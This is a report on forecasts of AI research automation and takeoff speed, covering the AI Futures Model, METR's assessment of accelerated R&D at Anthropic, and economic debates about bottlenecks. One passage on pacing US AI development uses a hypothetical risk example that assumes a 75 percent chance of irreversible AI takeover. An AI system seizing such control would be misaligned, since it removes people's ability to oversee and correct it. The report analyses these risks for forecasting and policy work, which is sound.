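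Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the gap between the two milestones hardly changed. This is partly because the model assumes a certain level of research taste when the AC arrives and has taste grow from there, which means an earlier AC also brings the later milestones forward.

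The forecasters expect time horizons to double faster at some point, because AI that can outperform people at tasks of any length has no finite time horizon. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa objected to how much depends on this assumption, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Changing a single parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last, can move the forecast for the AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspected that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to estimate this parameter precisely.

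The time horizon also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI's 50 percent time horizon seems to be about 20 times as long on software tasks with easily checked results as on METR's tasks. It is shorter on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies than on METR's. At four months per doubling, a factor of 20 is about 17 months of progress.

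In the comments on the April update, a forecaster who was evidently Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research at first described views somewhere between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After thinking more carefully, the forecaster reported being close to Lifland on both milestones, but expecting the AC sooner and TED-AI later. This implies a takeoff that starts earlier than Lifland's and lasts longer. Such a forecast would make sense if AI gets very good at checkable coding work well before it matches experts at everything else.

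### A simpler model that stops before takeoff

Kwa's alternative has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It treats coding and research taste as one kind of work, and calculates research output as:

research output = (human labour ÷ (1 − *f*))^α × compute^ζ

Here *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, which limit the pace of research, as in Amdahl's law. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and extra compute, respectively, speed up research. With α at about 0.21, near the middle of Kwa's range, automating 99 percent of the tasks puts 100 times as much human labour into each remaining task but makes research only about 2.6 times as fast, a smaller gain than the one from growth in compute.

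Kwa made several cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates all of the work. Even so, the median forecast is that AI will have automated 99 percent of AI research and development in 2032, though Kwa put little weight on the exact date. By 2035, most runs produce at least 300 times as much research as at the start and software at least 1,000 times as efficient. The exercise took about 15 hours.

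Kwa presents this as a forecast of dates, not of takeoff, which Kwa defines as the time from SAR to ASI and beyond. The model has no separate measure of research taste, so it cannot show what happens when AI becomes far better than people at choosing experiments. If that makes research many times more efficient, progress could be much faster than the model predicts.

It does, however, contain an interval from partial to nearly full automation. Kwa assumes AI had automated 25 to 50 percent of the work in January 2026, so reaching 99 percent in 2032 takes roughly six and a half years. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Depending on where the curve's steepness falls in Kwa's range, going from 20 to 99 percent takes between 4 and 11 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. Davidson's best guess for going from 20 to 100 percent of *all* cognitive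 tasks is four OOMs, at the bottom of that range.

The two curves also have different shapes. In Davidson's, the last orders of magnitude add the most tasks. In Kwa's, the step from 90 to 99 percent is 40 percent of the distance from 20 to 99 percent, and 100 percent is infinitely far away. The AI Futures Model avoids this for coding by setting the upper limit of its S-shaped curve at 105 percent, so that the curve passes 100 percent at a definite point. Kwa calls the choice of 105 somewhat arbitrary. There is little data on how hard the last few percent will be, yet assumptions about this largely determine how long it takes to finish automating the work.

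### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters added two other ways to locate the AC. The one they trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track the extra speed, which is uplift minus one. If this grows exponentially, the time to the AC is:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

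Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 when the AC arrives, and a doubling time of five months for the extra speed (the uplift minus 1). The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the AC would arrive in about May 2028.

The estimate is much more sensitive to some inputs than to others:

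| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Months to AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |

Raising the uplift at the AC to 32, the median in the full AI Futures Model, adds less than four months. This low sensitivity is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where nobody knows which horizon an AC would have. But the result depends heavily on engineers' current uplift, and estimates of that differ widely. A METR study found that AI made people only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR considered this too low, because people who found AI very useful were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic staff's average estimate was 4, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes as likely overstated.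 Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7 for all work on AI research, and AI Futures Project presumes that the figure for coding alone would be higher.

The surveys may be more useful for estimating the rate of growth. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. Their extra speed had grown 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. If employees consistently report twice the true extra speed, their answers still give the right doubling time, but the estimate will be wrong if they overstate it more as the AI improves. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

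In the full model, the forecasters use the current uplift and its growth rate to work out how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The extra speed from AI grows roughly exponentially at first, then faster as the Automated Coder gets closer, because few tasks are left for people to do.

The other new method uses the leading AI developer's annualised revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines results from many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this relationship until revenue reaches the level they would expect of a company that has just built an AC. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

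Each forecaster combines the three methods using their own weights, and uplift counts most. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three gave almost the same date. A rough fourth method gave a similar answer, with the AC arriving in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75 percent of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario, or in early 2028 at 60 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs to the three main methods. The forecasters tried to set their inputs without looking at the results, but acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

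### Changes to takeoff in August

Takeoff is also somewhat slower in the August version. In the earlier version, a better algorithm improved the AI as soon as researchers found it. The August version simulates the leading company's training run, so the AI improves only after the company trains a model with the new algorithm. This matters most for the fastest takeoffs, in which the earlier version fitted many rounds of improvement into less time than the training would have taken.

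Halstead, publishing a personal forecast for the first time, adjusted the interval from AC to TED-AI with explicit rules. Halstead capped the interval in each run at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, each with a 25 percent probability, to allow for automated chip design and production. Each run also had a 25 percent chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for unforeseen delays. An eight-year takeoff would average 5.75 years after the caps. A two-month takeoff would usually stay at two months but sometimes become six.

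Under these rules, at least a quarter of the adjusted runs reach TED-AI within two years of the AC, at least half within five years and at least three-quarters within ten, whatever the simulation produces. But readers can see how much of Halstead's forecast comes from judgement, which is harder to tell from Lifland's adjusted percentages.

From August, all the forecasters also assume that AI will advance as fast as the technology allows, without deliberate slowdowns. Some of them had already been assuming this, although their published explanation implied that they had allowed for slowdowns. If a government paused AI development for two years after the AC, the pause would lengthen the real interval by two years but would not make the forecast wrong.

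Research taste remained the least certain part of the forecast. In December, Kokotajlo had expected little new evidence about takeoff over the following year, but by August, early results from a new test had led Lifland to assume that taste improves somewhat faster. In October, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reported the test's full results in *TasteVal*, which measured how efficiently AI systems design experiments and learn from them. They found that since December 2025 this skill had doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about 8 points in Kokotajlo's August settings. Putting the faster rate into the model raised the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 percent and moved the median date of ASI from mid-2030 to late 2028.

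That calculation assumes that the recent trend will continue and that it also holds for the much larger experiments at leading companies. It also assumes that AI will get better at choosing research problems just as quickly, which the test does not measure. The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling rate is 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's original value. The result is better evidence of how sensitive the model is than of when ASI will arrive.

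### Where the 18 months come from

Some work on AI policy now uses a figure of 18 months for the interval from AC to TED-AI. The figure comes from a hypothetical example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 for slowing US AI development. One proposal would limit how much risk each company may take per month. In the example, which shows how a regulator might set that limit, risk assessors conclude that a full-speed takeoff would last 1.5 years and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The project's forecasters introduce these numbers "for the sake of example", right after writing that they are highly uncertain about takeoff speed.

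The 18-month figure therefore did not come from the AI Futures Model, and no one has published it as their median for this interval. It happens to match Kokotajlo's earlier median of 1.5 years, but that interval ended at ASI, a more demanding milestone than TED-AI.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, builds an economic model of AI regulation around the example and asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. Three companion papers build on the same model. In the scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and may be delayed by up to 12 months, so it can take at most 30 months. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, it needs at least 17.2 months to make the final system safe enough, even with all of the company's computing power. If it were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed,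 it would need more than 30 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

Gan at one point calls the 18 months the group's estimate, but later says they come from the worked example and that the scenario's numbers are not estimates. Gan also repeats the main results with a 36-month takeoff, and all but one of the policy comparisons point the same way. The general argument does not depend on the 18 months, but the thresholds in months and percentages do.

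## Autumn 2026: Evidence on which milestones have been reached

Measuring how long a takeoff lasts requires knowing when it began. This mattered little while every forecast put the start years away. By autumn 2026, some forecasters expected AI to take over AI research within a year, and Anthropic was close to its own threshold for AI-driven progress. There is almost no evidence on whether AI had reached Davidson's 20 percent mark, and a good deal more on the automation of AI research, though most of that comes from one company.

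### Twenty percent of cognitive tasks

Nobody has measured what share of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate, meaning take over profitably within a year if organisations made it a priority. Two tests come closest because they use real professional work. OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025. It collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experienced professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. A month later, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which counts how many complete freelance projects an AI agent can finish to a standard a client would accept.

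When the tests came out, the best model on GDPval matched or beat the human expert in about 48 percent of comparisons, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5 percent of the projects. Those scores are too old to describe AI in late 2026, but they show how hard it is to tell when AI reaches the 20 percent mark, since systems from the same few months scored far above 20 percent on one test and far below it on the other.

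Much of the difference comes from the size of the job. GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, while a freelance project fails if any essential part fails. Davidson's tasks are far smaller than both. Neither test covers the thinking that a plumber or a nurse does on the job. A 48 percent success rate also doesn't mean that AI can do 48 percent of tasks, because AI that wins about half the comparisons on every kind of task may not be reliable enough to take over any of them.

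Data on AI use measures how much people use AI, not how much of their work it could take over. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026, and reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. People are still working during the hours they spend directing an agent, so heavy use can make AI look more capable of replacing them than it is. Light use can have the opposite effect, because a firm may not be using AI that could already do much of its work.

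Surveys of how much AI helps have a similar problem. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. If the gain in value came entirely from AI taking over whole tasks, and people spent the time saved on equally valuable work, a gain of 1.4 times would mean that AI had taken over 29 percent of tasks, and a gain of 2 times would mean half. But AI could produce the same gain by helping a little with every task and taking over none. METR also gives reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as people reported.

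Even perfect data on current work would not show when AI reaches the 20 percent mark, because Davidson's definition allows a year for engineering and reorganisation. The only direct proof that AI could readily do a task in November 2026 would be firms handing it over to AI by November 2027. Researchers would also need a full list of the 2020 tasks with their weights, which does not exist. AI may already have passed the 20 percent mark, or may still be some way from it.

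Davidson's other version of the milestone, 20 percent of the tasks in AI research, is easier to compare with published figures. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading about 26 percent of its research and development tasks, up from zero in February. "Leading" means that people only supervise and give high-level direction, according to the Washington Post (Waldvogel 2026, *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work*). Taken at face value, these figures mean that one company passed 20 percent between February and September, slightly ahead of the end-of-2026 date in Crox's central scenario.

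That reading is generous. Anthropic also said that Claude was not working fully autonomously at any point, so the 26 percent of tasks still needed a person. The figure also covers only one company, and it is a share of tasks, whereas Davidson weights each research task by its contribution to progress. If the tasks that Claude leads are mostly routine, the weighted share could be well under 20 percent.

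### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure whether research is going faster instead of looking at tasks. On November 5, METR published the most thorough attempt so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company from August 12 to October 29. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

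Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies only to well-specified tasks, the kind with clear instructions and results that someone can grade. The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI:

| Basis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
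|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one. The 95 percent interval looks fairly narrow, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The public scores alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the pace doubled or hardly changed.

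METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

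Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and its staff saw evidence that nobody else outside the company has seen. Their conclusions, though still a matter of judgement, therefore deserve more weight than the benchmark scores alone would justify.

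Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup factor of just under 2, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses it when capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR, where Cotra works though not on this assessment,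 finds it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

The most serious challenge to the view that AI caused the speedup comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by about the same factor. nostalgebraist suggests that this was the same one-off gain from large-scale reasoning training, reaching Anthropic later. Nobody credited the 2024 speedup to coding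 agents, which were too weak at the time to explain it.

Epoch AI studied four measures of AI capability, found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and concluded that reasoning models seemed to be driving it. If Anthropic was partly catching up, the acceleration should look smaller across the whole industry than at Anthropic, and METR's figure does fall from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes every developer. METR says this drop could also be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

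The catch-up explanation is weaker for the most recent months. A one-time improvement in training could have raised the slope in late 2025, and METR agrees that causes other than AI were probably important then. METR's claim that AI was driving most of the acceleration by October 2026 rests mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders, including nostalgebraist, cannot examine it.

The shape of the curve is also disputed. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this view, AI is still speeding up research, but by less than the headline figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that a jump with no change in slope was defensible only while the graph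 was limited to public models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works this out in steps. Effective compute grows through larger training runs and through better algorithms, and AI has sped up only the algorithms. If algorithms normally supply a share *s* of all progress, they have to improve *m* times as fast as before to make the total go *A* times as fast:

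*m* = 1 + (*A* − 1)/*s*

For a doubling, *m* is 3 if algorithms supply half of progress and 2.5 if they supply two-thirds. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the acceleration is or how much of it AI caused.

The second step accounts for the compute that researchers need to run experiments. The supply of compute has not sped up. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling output with the same compute then takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.

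Finally, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. A company then needs ever more labour to sustain twice the old pace, but its human workforce grows no faster than before, so after some months AI has to provide more help than it did at the beginning. Cotra estimates a labour uplift of about 10 for October 2026, but acknowledges that it could be substantially higher or lower.

An uplift of 10 is as if each researcher had ten working days in every calendar day, which is much more useful than having ten times as many staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used a similar definition in April, which required the speed-up to apply to meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought it very unlikely at the time that Anthropic had reached even a factor of 4.

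Some evidence from inside the company fits the higher figure. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) considered what this eightfold increase would imply if the new code were as good as the old. Every economic model Kwa tried gave an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagreed with the assumptions.

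The match between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra's method magnifies any error in the starting figure. If the true acceleration is 1.4, as in METR's analysis of all developers, algorithms would have to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast. That would take about 2.6 to 3.2 times as much labour, before allowing for discoveries becoming harder. A modest change in the benchmark analysis can therefore reduce the estimated productivity of Anthropic's researchers with AI from ten times what it would be without AI to about three times.

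### The November forecasts

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project used it to estimate dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) first estimates that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical pace. This figure is consistent with taking 80 percent of a doubling on a log scale, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

The result surprised the forecasters, who had updated the AI Futures Model less than three months earlier. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group, the model's estimate was less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also predicted a smaller speed-up, of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

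The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive. They now describe an SAR roughly as AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human researchers, even if those researchers were the best in the world.

| Method | When the SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line until research taste reaches the SAR's level | July or September 2027 |
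| Extend staff's own reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far its tasks are automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on uplift | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI gave no real help a year ago |
| Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

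The first date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The first four methods leave out any further acceleration as AI improves, and including it would make the dates earlier. The staff reports could make the dates too early if people are overestimating how much AI helps them. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress can keep accelerating without faster growth in compute.

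The last method is the most sophisticated. The forecasters kept only the few model runs that agreed with METR, which is a sensible first response to the model's error, but a run can match one observation for the wrong reasons. Most of the remaining runs assume an AI with good research taste, and in the median case it already matched the median human researcher in September 2026, which METR did not establish. When the forecasters also required AI to have been speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth. The forecasters also looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

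These six estimates are not independent, because nearly all of them use the acceleration that METR measured or Anthropic's own data on automation and uplift. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the faster pace, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

All the forecasters in the group now expect an SAR to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of an SAR before 2029 at 50 percent. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

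Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation holds only if each part of the feedback loop between better AI and faster research stays strong. Davidson has examined these parts separately.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) suggests that each gain in capability provides much more useful research labour than Davidson had thought, since two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index seems to have produced a great deal of it. Davidson also asks how much extra labour speeds up research when compute does not grow any faster. A doubling of the pace of research at Anthropic counts against the extreme view that labour alone barely helps. Davidson finds a more moderate view more plausible, and the doubling is compatible with it: a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration at several times today's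 pace. METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but its analysis of them is redacted.

The third question is how much capability a given amount of research produces. Some of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from progress being easier, which suggests that the returns to research are a bit higher than Davidson had assumed. Even someone who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI is responsible should raise their estimate of these returns, unless hiring or the growth of compute for experiments also sped up.

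Davidson therefore makes a strong update towards full automation arriving sooner, and a moderate one towards progress accelerating afterwards. The first update mainly brings the start of takeoff forward, while the second shortens the interval from full automation to superintelligence. Davidson is less confident about the second than the AI Futures Project is, and writes that the evidence "could still go either way". In an earlier version of the post, Davidson wrote that a twofold speed-up from labour ruled out strong views about bottlenecks, but the later version is more cautious.

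Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027 instead of treating it as a serious possibility, since small errors in estimating the rate of an exponential can change the date a great deal. Mowshowitz also thinks much of the reaction was late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this kind of acceleration for months, and anyone who believed them would have learned little from METR.

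### Ahead of the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project calculates that a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the group had assumed in one of its rough forecasting methods that progress was only 60 to 75 percent as fast as in the scenario.

Five months after November 2026 is April 2027, a month after the superhuman coder arrives in the scenario, but this does not show that such a coder already exists. The original forecast gave a superhuman coder a multiplier of 5 for software progress. Cotra's arithmetic suggests that algorithms at Anthropic were improving two to three times as fast as before, which would put the company well short of the milestone. The two comparisons differ partly because the first concerns overall progress and the second software alone.

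The comparison also covers only how much AI speeds up research. In the scenario, AI has particular skills on particular dates, but a real company could match the scenario's pace of research with a different mix of AI skills.

### Why a measured pace does not identify a milestone

The Automated Coder (AC) and the SAR are both defined by what would happen if a company lost either its people or its AI. METR measured what happens when a company has both, and the same speed-up can come from AI that has reached the milestone or AI that has not. Suppose AI does 90 percent of a software project almost instantly but cannot do the rest at all. Engineers finish ten times as fast with its help, but it is not an AC because it would never finish alone. A company that does have an AC might see its research speed up only twofold, which is the low end of the AI Futures Model's range for the effect of unlimited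 coding labour.

Anthropic is very unlikely to have had an SAR in October 2026. Two other pieces of evidence are more decisive on this than the pace. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic also said that people were still involved in every task.

Whether it had an AC is less clear, because no company has reported comparing its AI working alone with its engineers working without AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's merged code, and that in May it succeeded at 76 percent of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. It still failed at about a quarter of those tasks, and Anthropic says its engineers direct and review the work. Without the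 engineers, Claude would have to complete the remaining tasks and notice its own mistakes.

Kokotajlo's formula from August gives a rough estimate of when the AC will arrive. It puts the AC at a coding uplift of 20 and assumes that the extra speed from AI doubles every five months. If staff really were 12 times as fast in October 2026, and the same figure applied to coding, the AC would arrive about four months later, in February 2027. If the true figure were 3, as the all-developer estimate implies, it would arrive after about 16 months, in February 2028. Coding has probably sped up more than other work, which would bring both dates forward. The one-year gap between them comes entirely from uncertainty about the current speedup.

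Better tests of capability would help, but they are getting harder to make. Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August estimate because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. On November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the same trend in METR's evaluations of public models, with the skills that matter for AI research growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

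Outsiders may also learn of a milestone late, because a company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it, or never release it at all. For this reason, METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. If a company used an AC internally for four months before releasing it, measuring from the release date would make the takeoff seem four months shorter than it was.

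## How the choice of milestones changes the answer

Published estimates of the length of takeoff run from about one year to more than six. Nearly all of them use different milestones, so a reader cannot tell from the numbers alone how much the forecasters disagree. Two people who expect the same events could still give estimates that differ several-fold.

### One course of events, several takeoffs

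In an invented example, the share of tasks that AI can do rises evenly from 20 to 100 percent while effective compute grows by four orders of magnitude (OOMs). Each OOM adds 20 percentage points, so AI reaches 50 percent after 1.5 OOMs and 80 percent after three. The length of takeoff then depends on the speed of progress and on where the observer starts counting:

| Stretch | Steady 1 OOM a year | Speed starts at 1 OOM a year and doubles with each OOM | Same doubling, but never above 2 OOMs a year |
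|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 100% | 4 years | 1.35 years | 2.2 years |
| From 50% to 100% | 2.5 years | 5 months | 1.25 years |
| From 80% to 100% | 1 year | 33 days | 6 months |
| Extra time if the last few tasks need 2 more OOMs | 2 years | 25 days | 1 year |

When the speed doubles with each OOM, the formula for the time between two points is:

years = (2^−*a* − 2^−*b*) ÷ ln 2

Here *a* and *b* are the OOMs crossed since the 20 percent mark. For the whole gap, this gives (1 − 1/16) ÷ 0.693, or 1.35 years.

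If automation advances at a steady rate, measuring from 50 percent instead of 20 percent shortens the takeoff by three-eighths. In the accelerating case, the same change shortens it by more than two-thirds, because early progress is slowest. The takeoff then lasts about a month when measured from 80 percent, compared with 16 months from 20 percent.

An interval that starts at an early milestone, such as 20 percent automation, could include decades of ordinary progress. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson notes that people may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700 with methods that never came close to automating the rest. AI might reach 20 percent with similarly limited methods.

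The end milestone matters most when the last few tasks are unusually hard. Suppose AI can do almost everything after four orders of magnitude of progress but needs two more to finish. Those last two add two years at a steady speed, but only 25 days if progress keeps accelerating.

However, progress may not keep accelerating while people still have to do some of the work. The right-hand column assumes that the tasks AI can't yet do limit progress to 2 OOMs a year until it can do all of them. This limit stretches the first four OOMs from 1.35 to 2.2 years and makes the tail last a full year. The total is 3.2 years, compared with 1.4 without the limit.

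Which column applies depends on which tasks are automated last. If those tasks are part of AI research, they could well limit its speed, but if they are a nurse's decisions on a hospital ward, AI research can speed up without them. In that case, measuring takeoff to the point where AI does all the tasks in the economy might show a long takeoff, even though AI research had sped up much earlier.

### How long acceleration can last

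In the middle column, every OOM after the fourth, without limit, would fit into the 33 days that follow it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this kind of growth singular, because capability would become infinite at a definite date. Nobody expects that to happen literally, but the equations could still describe a long stretch of progress before some limit takes over.

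Ord argues that singular growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, because each cycle of the feedback loop takes time. An AI has to help design its successor, which the company must then build before it can help design the next one. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time. Growth cannot be singular unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, however large the gain from each cycle. If a company needed at least two months to build each new system, the 33-day stretch from 80 to 100 percent would be too short for even one generation.

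Growth can also be faster than any exponential without being singular. Suppose the speed in the example increases by 1 OOM per year for each OOM crossed, instead of doubling. Crossing the four OOMs then takes 1.6 years, not much longer than 1.35. But the stretch from 80 to 100 percent takes 81 days instead of 33, and the tail adds four months instead of 25 days. The two curves are almost identical over the first OOM or so, so measurements from early in a takeoff would be little help in predicting how it ends.

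### Weak links

Some economists expect the tasks not yet automated to hold back progress for a very long time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide work in key sectors of the US economy into tasks and estimate how automation contributed to past growth. They find that, within tasks, the productivity of capital such as machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. On their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines.

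The tasks that people still do become the weak links. If software made up 2 percent of an economy's output, unlimited free software would make that economy only about 2 percent richer, since everything else would take as much work as before. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, summarises the resulting forecasts as output about 4 percent higher by 2040, with a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

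The argument applies to research as well. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth speeds up only once machines take over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. Jones adds that the risks may arrive sooner than the benefits, because breaking one link can do great harm. For example, someone could use AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system. An interval that ends at 100 percent of tasks could therefore end too late for anyone concerned with safety.

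The main reply is that weak links limit how much a given amount of automation achieves, but don't determine how fast automation spreads. If people do 10 percent of the tasks and output can rise at most tenfold, cutting their share to 1 percent raises the limit to a hundredfold. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a 2026 growth model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reaches a similar view, but describes the evidence as indirect and says nobody has direct evidence on how far time-consuming processes would hold research back.

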